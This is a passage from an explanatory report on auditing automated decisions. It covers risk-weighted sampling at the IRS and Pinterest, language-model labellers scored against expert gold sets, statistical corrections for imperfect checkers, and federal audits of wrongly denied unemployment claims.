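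The US Internal Revenue Service uses separate audits to estimate unreported tax and to collect unpaid tax. For the estimate, it audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year. For collection, it selects other returns using risk scores. Henderson and colleagues used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate a system that combined both purposes, with 600 audits a year.

Always auditing the tax returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million for random selection. But a model trained on those audits was off by 16.4% on average when it estimated underpayment across all taxpayers. Random selection weighted toward riskier returns recovered $41.5 million, and its weighted estimates were off by 0.4% on average. Individual estimates varied about twice as much as with fully random selection, so the researchers also tested milder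 weighting. An agency that wants a dependable error rate from one month's audit should weight its sample less heavily toward risky cases than one that mainly wants to find mistakes.

### Stopping an audit early

The sample-size formula assumes that auditors fix the number of cases in advance. If they look at the results after every batch and stop when the error rate looks acceptable, an ordinary 95% interval will miss the true error rate more than 5% of the time. *Confidence sequences* give intervals that remain valid whenever the auditors stop.

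Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, applied confidence sequences to 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, where experts had corrected the species labels. To estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence, an auditor using their method would have to check a median of 603 records, compared with 4,021 using an earlier kind of confidence sequence. A textbook calculation gave 1,481, but it relied on the true variance, which an auditor wouldn't know.

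Part of the saving came from predicting which groups of records were most uncertain and checking more of those. The method always reserves part of the selection probability for random draws across the remaining records, so no group is excluded. The savings varied across the study's four datasets. On one, a competing method typically needed fewer checks but reached the target in only three-quarters of runs.

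Lin and colleagues also chose records according to how much a correction would matter. The Kenyan records were meant to support payments for conservation, and mistaking cattle for a lion inflates a biodiversity score far more than confusing two common species. A benefits agency could similarly give more weight to denials that leave someone with no income.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has used risk-weighted sampling every day for more than a year, across several policies. Dobi and colleagues measure *prevalence*, the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy, so an image with a million views counts a million times as much as an image with one.

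Each item that users saw that day gets a sampling weight:

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from models that Pinterest already uses to find violations. The constant ensures that low-scoring items can still be sampled, and an item without a score gets a typical score, such as the day's median. To avoid holding tens of millions of items in memory, the software gives each item a random key, −log(U) ÷ weight, where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and keeps only the items with the smallest keys. Items with larger weights tend to have smaller keys, so they are more likely to be kept.

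A language model then labels the sampled items under the written policy, and people check a random share of its labels, since its mistakes would also distort the result. Pinterest calculates prevalence with the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator:

prevalence = Σ(views × violation ÷ p) ÷ Σ(views ÷ p)

The violation term is 1 for prohibited content and 0 otherwise, and p is the item's chance of selection on a single draw. The formula strictly applies only when an item can be drawn more than once. Pinterest's random keys select each item at most once, but Dobi and colleagues found that sampling with and without repeats gave similar estimates for large populations.

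Because p is almost proportional to views multiplied by risk score, dividing views by p gives a weight of roughly one over the risk score. Suppose a sample has five items with a score of 0.9, four of them prohibited, and five items with a score of 0.1, none of them prohibited. The unweighted prohibited share is 40%. Each high-risk item has a weight of about 1.1 and each low-risk item has a weight of 10, so the weighted estimate is 8%.

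In three policy areas, samples drawn with the risk score had 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share of violations found in samples drawn by views alone, at the same labelling cost. Pinterest also stores how each sampled item's views divide by country, age of content and part of the app, so staff can use the same daily sample to estimate prevalence in each.

The researchers tested heavier use of the score by raising it to different powers before calculating the weights. They simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were prohibited, and drew samples of 10,000. A power of one narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score. A power of two narrowed it by about another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the actual sample. At a power of four, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, yet the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at a power of one because a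 handful of low-scoring items with enormous weights dominated every estimate.

They also simulated drift by making the score worse at separating prohibited from permitted content. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval widened by 27% under moderate drift and 63% under severe drift. Kish's effective sample size barely changed, so monitoring it would not have revealed the loss of precision. The interval widened because they found fewer violations, so Pinterest's dashboards also track that count. When staff replace the scoring model in production, they run the old and new scores side by side to check that the estimates agree.

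Pinterest also calculates the smallest real change between two weekly averages that it has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Policy area | Items labelled a day | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

The changes are relative to each area's usual level, so a 6% rise from a prevalence of 1% would take it to 1.06%. The areas need different numbers of labels because they differ in how common violations are and how well the risk score works, and Area C needs the fewest. As a rule of thumb, the smallest detectable weekly change is about 0.76 times the daily margin of error, so a daily margin of 8% of the usual level would let Pinterest detect a change of about 6%. This is a best case because it assumes that one day's error is independent of the next day's.

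More labels do not always reduce daily swings in the estimates. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, these swings come less from sampling than from ambiguous cases and changes in what people post. Their production results come from the company's own staff, who keep the actual prevalence levels confidential, so outsiders can repeat the simulations but cannot check the live system.

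### From content seen to decisions made

Pinterest's system measures what users saw, not whether its enforcement decisions were right. Its labels trigger no action against any post or user. The system also cannot detect most wrong removals, because a post that Pinterest removes before anyone sees it has no views, so it cannot be sampled.

The sampling method carries over to a decision audit with a few substitutions:

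| | Pinterest's measurement | A decision audit |
|---|---|---|
| What auditors draw | Items seen in a day | Decisions made in a month |
| What each one counts for | Its views | One decision, or the money at stake |
| Risk score | Chance that the content breaks the policy | Chance that the decision was wrong |
| Expert's question | Does the content break the policy? | Does the reference decision differ from the system's? |

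The risk score needs the most care. A post with a high violation score probably deserved removal, so auditors who used Pinterest's score unchanged would focus on the removals least likely to be mistaken. A score for decision audits could instead use past audit findings, disagreement between repeat runs, or signs of a badly scanned document.

Auditors must also define which decisions the estimate covers. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which deals with content removals, recommends limiting each calculation to one policy area, market, language, part of the product, model version, enforcement path and time window. Results for one combination do not apply to another. If the benefits agency changes its prompt on the 15th, it should sample decisions from before and after the change separately, because a combined rate might not be accurate for either version.

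### Why favourable decisions belong in the sample

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, recommended that the company continuously audit a "statistically representative sample" of automated removals. Meta reported that it had done so or was already doing it, but published no evidence. A sample of removals can only measure precision, the share of removals that were correct. To estimate how many harmful posts its systems missed, Meta would also need to sample posts they left up.

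The benefits agency has the same need. Its recall depends on the 1,600 claims it wrongly approved, and auditing more denials would not reveal them. An audit of denials alone can also make the wrong change look like an improvement. If the system began approving every doubtful claim, the audit would show only the rise in precision.

Errors among approvals are rare, so measuring them takes more checks. With four wrong decisions in 200 sampled approvals, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 0.8% to 5%, or roughly 600 to 4,000 wrong approvals a month. Even if the agency knew that exactly 18,000 denials were correct, its recall could be from 82% to 97%. US unemployment insurance programmes sample paid and denied claims separately, which lets them set the number of checks for each.

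The list auditors sample from must also include cases with less obvious outcomes. If the software closes a claim because a form is missing, the claimant gets no money, but a database may record neither an approval nor a denial. If an agency leaves such claims off the list, auditors cannot select them.

### What to record about each decision

Auditors can decide a case again only if they have the information the system had. The agency has to keep that information for every decision, because it does not know in advance which ones it will sample.

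| Record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood on the day, including original documents and the data extracted from them | Separates a misread payslip from a misapplied rule, and keeps out evidence that arrived later |
| Policy version | Tells the expert which text to apply |
| Model version, with the prompt, code and settings | Lets engineers rerun the case and find which change introduced an error |
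| Stated reason | Exposes a correct outcome reached under the wrong rule |
| Whether a person reviewed or changed the result | Separates the software's mistakes from the reviewer's |

Suppose a claimant sends an unreadable payslip in March as proof of a pay cut, and the system denies the claim. The claimant sends a clear copy in May. An auditor who sees only the clear copy in June might call the March denial an error, although the system had no legible evidence of the pay cut at the time. The claimant may now deserve the benefit, but the audit would have misjudged the original decision.

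The audit must keep its own records. Pinterest stores the identity and sampling weight of every sampled item, and the policy, prompt and model versions used to produce each label. The weights are needed to compute an unbiased estimate from a risk-weighted sample. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* adds that a platform must attach each reversal to the group of decisions it came from, no matter when the reversal happens. Otherwise, a successful appeal in June against a removal in March would count as a mistake by June's system.

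These files contain payslips, medical details or private messages, so an agency also has to restrict access and set a deletion date. Pinterest keeps its samples and labels in access-controlled tables with retention limits. The deletion date should fall after the audit and any appeal, or the agency will lose the evidence it needs to correct the decision.

Missing records can bias a random sample. Suppose the agency samples 200 denials, cannot reconstruct ten of them, and finds 19 errors among the other 190. The error rate within the sample could be anywhere from 9.5% to 14.5%, depending on how many of the missing ten were errors. Replacing them with files that are easier to find would hide this uncertainty and could understate the error rate, because the system may have failed on those cases for the same reason that their records are incomplete.

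## Who decides what the right decision was?

An audit scores a system against reference decisions, so mistakes in the reference decisions distort the score. Suppose the invented agency's experts recheck all 20,000 of a month's denials, 2,000 of which are wrong, and correctly judge 95% of the wrong denials and 95% of the correct ones. They would catch 1,900 of the wrong denials but also mark 900 of the 18,000 correct ones as wrong. The audit would report an error rate of 14% when the true rate is 10%.

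### Sources ranked by trust and cost

The people who know a policy best have time to decide very few cases. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) call the trade-off between trust, scale and cost a "Pyramid of Truth". At the top, Pinterest's policy experts write the rules and have the final say on what they mean. Trained specialists rank below them, then experienced reviewers who lead teams. Large teams of ordinary reviewers and automated labellers, including language models, form the base.

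| Source | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy authors | Know what each rule is meant to cover | Can decide few cases, and may rely on intentions that the text doesn't express |
| Trained experts | Handle exceptions and borderline cases well | Expensive and scarce |
| Majority of three reviewers | Outvotes one person's slip | Costs three reviews and keeps any misreading that two of them share |
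| Single reviewer | Costs one review | Nobody notices a slip |
| Language model | Labels thousands of cases in hours | Can repeat one mistake in all of them |

The ranking describes which sources are usually more reliable, but even a source near the top can be wrong. For example, a court may reject the interpretation of a statute in an agency's manual. An agency should therefore decide in advance whose answer counts for which questions.

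### Deciding a case again

Experts should decide each case without seeing the system's answer or its reasons. An expert who sees "denied" on a file may look for grounds to agree, and the audit would then miss errors. Staff should also mix approvals into each batch of denials, because an expert who knows that every case in the batch was denied knows the outcome even if it has been removed from the file.

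A single expert can still make a mistake. In double review, two experts decide the case independently and a third person adjudicates if they disagree, as Majumdar and colleagues did with the Bluesky posts. The adjudicator should see both experts' reasons but not know which expert agreed with the system. An agency that can't review every case twice can give a random sample to two experts to estimate how often a second expert would disagree with the first.

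Adjudicators also need to be able to answer "the policy does not settle this". Suppose the agency's experts review 400 denials and find 40 clearly wrong, 348 clearly right and 12 unsettled by the policy. The audit should report 10% wrong and 3% unsettled. If the form allowed only "right" or "wrong" and they split the unsettled cases evenly, the reported error rate would rise to 11.5%, and engineers might look for a software fault in six cases where the policy needs clearer wording.

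Pinterest's experts sort disputed material in a similar way. Dobi and colleagues report that when widely seen posts keep appearing in the daily samples as violations, experts decide whether each one reflects an ambiguous policy, a new kind of threat or a false detection. An ambiguous policy is clarified, new threats go to the enforcement teams, and false detections are used in the gold set and the prompt.

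### How Pinterest builds its gold set

Pinterest scores human reviewers and language models on the same gold set. Experts label every item in the set and resolve disagreements. The set shows how a reviewer or model handles the full range of content, including rare cases that a random sample might not contain.

Candidates for the gold set come from sources such as user reports and Pinterest's daily samples of what people see. Software turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and a model uses the embedding to predict whether the item is already in the set. A low score means the item looks unfamiliar, so Pinterest prioritises low-scoring items when choosing what the experts label next. At the benefits agency, the same method would favour claims supported by invoices if nearly all the gold cases relied on payslips.

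Pinterest measures coverage by sorting images into 256 groups of similar content and calculating the share of groups with at least one gold item. It also uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the mix of groups in the gold set differs from the mix in live content. The divergence runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no groups in common. Some difference is deliberate because the gold set contains a higher share of rare and borderline items than live content does.

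The coverage measure is limited because one item is enough to cover a group, and because the groups depend on what images show, not on which rule applies to them. An exception for art could apply to only one of two similar nudes. A benefits agency could instead count how many clauses of its policy have at least one gold case, starting with each listed good cause for quitting a job.

Pinterest never edits a published version of the gold set. New items go into a new version, and each label refers to a particular version of the policy. Staff can therefore repeat a March test in June on the same cases.

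### People and models on the same test

Tian and colleagues compared human reviewers with language models on a gold set of adult content. They published the results only as percentage-point differences from a single non-expert reviewer. The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that a labeller wrongly flagged.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
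| Majority of three reviewers | +3.6 | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5, prompt to limit false positives | −5.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | +0.9 | +13.5 | +16.5 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced prompt | −3.2 | +9.0 | +20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | −6.9 | +22.5 | +47.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, balanced prompt | −10.9 | +22.6 | +57.2 |

Only the three-person majority caught more prohibited items while wrongly flagging fewer permitted ones. For the models, catching more prohibited items mostly meant wrongly flagging more permitted ones too. Changing GPT-5's prompt raised its recall by almost 24 points and its false positive rate by 17.

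Tian and colleagues conclude that the models were about as good as a single non-expert reviewer. This is generous to most of the models, since all of them scored below the single reviewer when the researchers subtracted the false positive rate from recall, although GPT-5 with the balanced prompt was only 3 points behind. The gold set contains many borderline items and roughly equal numbers of prohibited and permitted items, so the models would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary permitted content.

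Newer models came closer to human reviewers when Dobi and colleagues tested them in two unnamed policy areas. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 4.0 points higher recall than a single reviewer, but also a 3.3 points higher false positive rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a false positive rate 2.7 points lower than the reviewer's, but its recall was 14.0 points lower. A majority vote of three model labels matched Opus's false positive rate, with recall only 5.0 points below the reviewer's. In the other area, the vote was within a point of the single reviewer on both measures. The gold sets and prompts differed from those in the earlier test, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. A majority vote of three people still had higher recall than the model vote in both areas.

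### Drift, faults and changes of policy

If a model's score falls, the content may have changed or the software may have broken. Pinterest tests for these separately. Staff check for changes in content by scoring the model on the items experts added in the latest gold set. They check for faults by rerunning the same model and prompt on an old version of the gold set. The cases and settings are unchanged, so a significant difference in score points to a bug, an altered software component or randomness in the model's output.

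A weakness of the test for changing content is that Pinterest looks for unfamiliar items to add, and these may be harder than the older ones even if live content hasn't changed. Giving the new items to human reviewers as well would help show whether they are harder for everyone.

When a policy changes, Pinterest's experts relabel the existing gold set under the new text. Comparing the old and new labels shows which cases are now labeled differently, before the company changes any prompt or retrains any reviewer. Staff then score people and models against only the new labels.

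Suppose the benefits agency's policy lowers the minimum pay cut that counts as good cause from 20% to 15%. Gold cases with cuts from 15% to just under 20% should switch from denial to approval. If claims about unsafe workplaces switch too, the experts have either found an unintended effect of the new wording or misread it. The agency can find out which before it applies the new rule to any claimant. Decisions made before the change keep their old reference decisions.

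### Language models as checkers

Estimates based on a few hundred expert decisions have wide margins of error, and a language model can recheck the rest of the caseload under the written policy. Pinterest used to have three people label each item when it measured how much prohibited content users saw. Tian and colleagues report that moving this work to a language model cut the cost more than 30-fold and the turnaround time 10-fold. According to Dobi and colleagues, the automated system can label more than a million items a day, about 100 times as many as human reviewers could.

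The model adds errors of its own, and labelling more cases doesn't remove them. A model that wrongly flags 5% of correct denials will do so whether it checks 400 files or 20,000, so a larger run makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Before Pinterest uses a model for a policy area, the model must meet a minimum standard on the gold set, and its estimate must be close enough to one based on majority votes among three people.

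### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An agency that knows how often its checker makes each kind of mistake can correct the total. Let θ be the true share of denials that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong denials that the checker flags, and *f* the share of correct denials that it flags by mistake. The share of all denials that it flags, *p*, is:

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If the agency's checker catches 90% of wrong denials and flags 5% of correct ones, it reports:

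(0.90 × 10%) + (0.05 × 90%) = 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%

The first equation can also be written as p = f + (r − f)θ. Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by (r − f) gives the correction:

θ = (p − f) ÷ (r − f)

θ = (13.5% − 5%) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 8.5% ÷ 0.85 = 10%

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. They assume that people either agree on the right answer or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes, so an agency needs to settle any disputed cases before it uses the formula.

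The correction fixes the estimated rate of wrong denials but doesn't identify which denials are wrong. The checker flags 2,700 denials, of which 1,800 are wrong and 900 are correct, and it misses another 200 wrong ones. Someone still has to read a flagged file before the agency reverses the decision.

The divisor, r − f, measures the checker's quality and is known as *Youden's J*. It is 0.85 here. If J were 0.2, the formula would multiply any error in the flagged share by five. If J were zero, the checker would flag right and wrong denials at the same rate, and no correction would be possible.

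### Why false positives dominate when errors are rare

Suppose the agency uses a checker with the same *r* and *f* on its 80,000 approvals, of which 2% are wrong. The checker would flag 1,440 of the 1,600 wrong approvals and 3,920 of the 78,400 correct ones. The reported error rate would be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and almost three-quarters of the flags would be mistaken.

A checker that caught every wrong approval would report an error rate of 6.9%, even further from the true rate of 2%. Halving the false positive rate to 2.5% would lower the reported figure to about 4.3%. False positives affect the figure more than missed errors do because correct approvals outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

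The problem is worse for rare violations. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if violations make up 0.1% of views, a labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate overstates that share by about 90%. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a set level. When a measurement suddenly rises, staff relabel the items and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the rise as real.

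Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured level, or when the gap between the model's labels and people's labels is nearly as large as the changes it wants to detect. The agency's checker has a false positive rate of 5% and a measured level of 13.5%, which puts it well past the first threshold.

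### Combining many model labels with a few expert ones

Statisticians introduced *prediction-powered inference* in 2023 as another way to combine many machine labels with a few trusted ones. It estimates the checker's average error without calculating *r* and *f*.

Suppose experts decide a random sample of 400 denials and find 40 wrong. The checker flags 54 of the same 400, made up of 36 wrong denials and 18 correct ones. It therefore overstates the error rate by 14 in 400, or 3.5 points. It flags 13.5% of the remaining 19,600 denials, so the estimate is:

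13.5% − 3.5% = 10%

If the experts' cases came from a risk-weighted sample, the agency would have to weight them by their chance of selection when it calculated the 3.5 points.

A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the checker:

estimate = experts' error rate + λ × (share flagged in the other cases − share flagged in the experts' cases)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, while setting it to 0 leaves out the checker's labels and uses only the experts' sample. The best value depends on how closely the checker's labels track the experts' decisions.

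*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of each method. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, that these formulas give for the agency. Each column uses 400 expert decisions and the checker's labels on every other case.

| Method | Denials (10% wrong) | Approvals (2% wrong) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts' sample alone | 1.5 | 0.7 |
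| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 1.0 | 0.6 |

For denials, PPI++ with 400 expert decisions is as precise as about 880 expert decisions alone. For approvals, the Rogan-Gladen correction is much less precise than ignoring the checker. Nearly all of the correction's uncertainty comes from estimating the false positive rate, and dividing by *J* increases that uncertainty. PPI++ avoids this by giving the checker less weight, with a λ of about 0.27 for approvals and 0.64 for denials.

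Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than having experts decide the same number of cases directly. A checker that is equally accurate on right and wrong decisions, and can label an unlimited number of cases, must be right more than about 85% of the time to help. At 90%, it helps only if the true error rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven language models they tested as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark.

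The advantage of PPI++ is also less certain than it looks in the table. Chen and colleagues show that PPI++ is unbiased when λ doesn't depend on the expert decisions, but auditors usually have to choose λ using those same decisions. Only about eight of the 400 sampled approvals would be wrong, which gives auditors little information for choosing λ. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that in some practical settings PPI++ can make an estimate worse, and that its confidence intervals can contain the true value less often than they should. An agency with few expert decisions should publish the estimate from those decisions alone beside the combined one.

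### When the checker's error rates change

An agency may want to save money by reusing last month's expert decisions. Suppose wrong denials rise from 10% to 20% and the checker, as accurate as before, flags 22% of denials. The Rogan-Gladen correction would return the true 20%, but prediction-powered inference would subtract last month's 3.5-point correction and return 18.5%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where only the Rogan-Gladen correction remained unbiased when the true rate changed.

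The Rogan-Gladen correction depends on a different assumption, that the checker still catches the same share of wrong decisions and wrongly flags the same share of correct ones. Repairing the system can make that assumption false. Suppose engineers edit the prompt and 10% of denials are still wrong, but the remaining mistakes are subtler and the checker now catches only 60% of them. It would flag 10.5% of denials, and the correction with the old rates would give an estimated error rate of about 6.5%, so the agency would announce an improvement that hadn't happened.

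Using the same judge error rates for two models can reverse a comparison between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (*J* = 0.09) than for Qwen (*J* = 0.38). When Fiedler used a single set of error rates for both, the Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49). PPI++ with separate trusted labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead.

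On mathematics questions, the judge's *J* did not differ clearly between the two models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. Similar values of *J* are therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates with confidence intervals and making weaker claims when *J* is low or differs between models. The safest course for the agency is to have experts decide a fresh random sample for each version of the system it compares.

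### Mistakes that everyone shares

Suppose the written policy measures a pay cut by weekly earnings, but the system compares hourly rates, so it denies people whose hours fell by a third. These cases account for 500 of the month's 2,000 wrong denials.

If the checker makes the same mistake but the experts don't, the audit still works. The checker now catches only 1,350 of the 2,000 wrong denials, or 67.5%, and flags 11.25% of denials in all. The experts' sample reveals the lower catch rate, and the correction returns the right answer:

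(11.25% − 5%) ÷ (0.675 − 0.05) = 10%

If the experts also compare hourly rates, they will find only 1,500 wrong denials and report 7.5%. Both correction methods adjust the checker's labels toward the experts' answers, so their estimates will also move toward 7.5%. Kappa will be high because the experts will agree with each other. Tian and colleagues treat high agreement and low accuracy on the gold set as a sign that reviewers share a misunderstanding, but this test works only if the gold set is correct.

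Experts can easily misread a rule the same way a system does, because they may have learned it from the same manual that an engineer used to write the prompt. At Pinterest, policy specialists review the labelling prompt and also label the gold set, so a specialist's mistake could enter both.

One remedy is to give some cases to a qualified outsider, such as a welfare lawyer, who decides them from the statute without seeing the agency's manual. Someone reading "weekly earnings" for the first time may notice a problem that agency staff no longer see. Outsiders also make mistakes that an experienced official would avoid, so someone has to adjudicate each disagreement, and that person may also have learned the rule from the manual.

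Experts can also record the clause they applied and the facts they compared. A policy author who sees "hourly rate: no change" beside a rule about weekly earnings can spot the problem without deciding the whole case again. Recording this takes more time, and it won't expose a misreading that the policy author shares.

Auditors can recheck cases where the checker disagreed with the experts instead of assuming the checker was wrong. The reviewers should not know which answer came from the experts, or they may defend it. Pinterest's experts rechecked the labels in one of its gold sets before Dobi and colleagues scored the newer models against it. Using a different company's model as the checker may produce more useful disagreements, but two models can still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

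Finally, the agency can add to its gold set cases that a court or tribunal has already decided. These answers come from outside the agency, so they can show when all its experts are wrong about a question. But they cover only questions that someone has taken to a hearing, and a person whose hours were cut may never have learned that the rule was about weekly earnings.

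## What have audits of deployed systems found?

About 12% of the unemployment benefit denials that US states issued in 2023 were wrong, according to the federal programme that checks them. Software and staff both contribute to those decisions, as in most processes that public auditors examine, so the error rates reflect the whole process, not just the software.

### A weekly sample of unemployment claims

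The programme is called Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM). Each week, every state draws a random sample of its payments and denials, and trained investigators reconstruct each claim, as the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains. The ten states with the smallest workloads check 360 paid claims a year, and the others check 480. Since August 2001, states have also sampled 150 denials a year of each of three types:

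- **Monetary.** The claimant earned too little or worked too few hours in the base period, usually the first four of the last five completed quarters.
- **Separation.** The claimant lost the job in a way that rules out benefits, such as quitting without good cause.
- **Nonseparation.** The claimant did not meet a continuing condition, such as looking for work or reporting income.

Investigators apply the state's law and official written policies. They also contact claimants, employers and third parties, so they can find facts the state never had. BAM therefore measures whether the denial was right given all the facts found, which is a harder test than whether the state decided correctly on the evidence it had.

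An investigation of a paid claim covers everything that affects eligibility for the sampled week, but an investigation of a denial covers only the issue that led to it. A denial for quitting without good cause therefore counts as improper if the claimant had good cause, even if the claimant was ineligible for another reason.

In 2024, investigators completed about 98% of sampled cases of every type. But they did not interview the claimant in 56% of monetary denials, 50% of separation denials and 41% of nonseparation denials, compared with 19% of paid claims. Some of those claimants could have shown that their denial was wrong, so the published rates of wrong denials may be too low.

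The rates for 2023 come from O’Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, an analysis for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights.

| Type of denial | Estimated denials | Improper nationally | Examples of high state rates |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Monetary | 1,430,000 | 11.3% | Georgia 34.8%, California 25.6% |
| Separation | 1,407,000 | 11.1% | Massachusetts 26.5%, California 23.1% |
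| Nonseparation | 3,296,000 | 12.9% | California 36.4%, New Hampshire 23.2% |

Together, these rates imply about 740,000 improper denials in the year. The rates varied widely by state. Massachusetts had the highest rate of improper separation denials, while in Utah only 0.7% of separation denials contained an error of any kind. O'Rourke warns against ranking states by these figures because state laws differ.

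The state samples are also small. Massachusetts had 134 separation cases, so a simple calculation puts its true rate between about 19% and 34%. Its rate was 14% the year before, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a rise that large. New Mexico's improper rate for monetary denials fell from 52.6% in 2019 to 15.8% in 2023.

None of these figures separates automated decisions from manual ones. The investigators' forms for monetary and separation denials record how the claimant filed, but have no field for whether software or a staff member made the decision. O'Rourke cites a study of BAM data that linked complex eligibility rules to higher rates of administrative error and found that automating the work did not weaken the link.

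### What happened to the people wrongly denied

Finding an error did not always lead to a payment. Claimants received money in about 42% of the improper separation denials. In another 34%, the state owed nothing because the claimant was ineligible for a different reason or had not claimed the weeks in question. In the remaining 23%, the state could not act, sometimes because finality rules stopped it from reopening older decisions.

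The unclaimed weeks result partly from the denials. A person told that they do not qualify may stop filing weekly claims, and the state then cannot pay for those weeks even if it reverses its decision. Georgia could not correct about three-quarters of the improper monetary denials.

These outcomes concern only the sampled claimants. States investigated about one in 180 separation denials, so most people who were wrongly denied had to discover the mistake themselves. The audit would help them mainly by leading states to fix the process that caused the mistake.

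### Bad categories behind an average

The national rate for nonseparation denials combines several kinds of decision with very different records.

| Reason for denial | Share of nonseparation denials | Improper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reporting requirements | 44.0% | 9.1% |
| Availability for work | 9.3% | 11.7% |
| Ability to work | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| Disqualifying or unreported income | 10.0% | 15.1% |
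| Work search | 13.8% | 16.1% |
| Other | 14.0% | 21.5% |

The reporting category lowers the average error rate because it is both the largest and the most accurate. The least accurate category, "Other", is also the least informative, because it covers matters as different as immigration status, seasonal work and refusing a suitable job. In California it made up 59% of nonseparation denials, and 47% of those were improper. The state would need a finer breakdown to know which rule or form to change.

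In Massachusetts, 21% of denials for quitting were improper, compared with 45% of denials for being dismissed. The 45% figure rests on about 30 cases, because dismissals made up less than a quarter of the separation sample. That is too few to give a precise error rate, but the result justifies reviewing more dismissal files.

Some categories mark errors that have already been found and don't help predict new ones. In California, 28% of monetary denials involved a redetermination, where the state looked at the claimant's earnings again, and these made up about 95% of improper denials. O'Rourke suggests that redeterminations happen in harder cases, where wage records are incomplete. But the state can also find and correct wrong denials through redeterminations. The group's error rate would then be high because someone had already noticed the errors, and the state could not use redeterminations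 to pick out risky claims in advance.

An average can also mix different kinds of error. BAM found errors in 97% of California's monetary denials, although only 26% of the denials were improper. In most of the others, the state had mishandled the alternative base period, a second calculation that uses more recent earnings, but the claimant would not have qualified anyway. These errors still matter to claimants, who need to know the real grounds for a denial to challenge it. But an agency that published only the 97% figure would greatly overstate how many people had lost money.

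### Wrong facts and wrong judgments

BAM also records what the state had done about each improper denial before the investigation ended. The figures are percentages of improper denials nationally in 2023 and omit rare categories.

| What the state had done | Monetary | Separation | Nonseparation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Followed its procedure, which could not detect the error | 45% | 21% | 38% |
| Identified the issue but took the wrong action | 11% | 50% | 33% |
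| Identified the issue but did not resolve it | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| Did not follow its procedure | 10% | 17% | 8% |
| Resolved the error | 13% | 2% | 10% |

In nearly half of improper monetary decisions, following the procedure correctly would not have revealed the mistake. These decisions mostly compare recorded earnings with a threshold, which software can do well, but the record may be wrong. An employer may have under-reported a worker's wages, or wrongly treated the worker as an independent contractor and reported none. A program that applied the threshold perfectly to that record would still deny the claim.

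In Georgia, incorrect base-period wages accounted for 98% of the errors in monetary denials. In a separate sample of claims the state had paid, the recorded wages were right only half the time. When they were too low, the average shortfall was about $6,000.

In separation decisions, which settle questions such as whether a claimant had good cause to quit, the state had identified the relevant issue but handled it wrongly in half of the improper denials. The evidence does not show that bad data causes most errors in every type of decision, so an agency has to diagnose each type separately. Better wage records would do little for a claimant if an official misjudged their reason for quitting.

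States also skipped steps that could have changed the result. In states whose law provides for an alternative base period, only 39% of claimants with a monetary denial received a decision on whether they qualified under that period.

### Medicare Advantage and the choice of rulebook

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, which must cover what traditional Medicare covers. The government pays each insurer a fixed amount per member, so it keeps more money if it pays for less care. In 2022, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a decision audit of these plans, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*.

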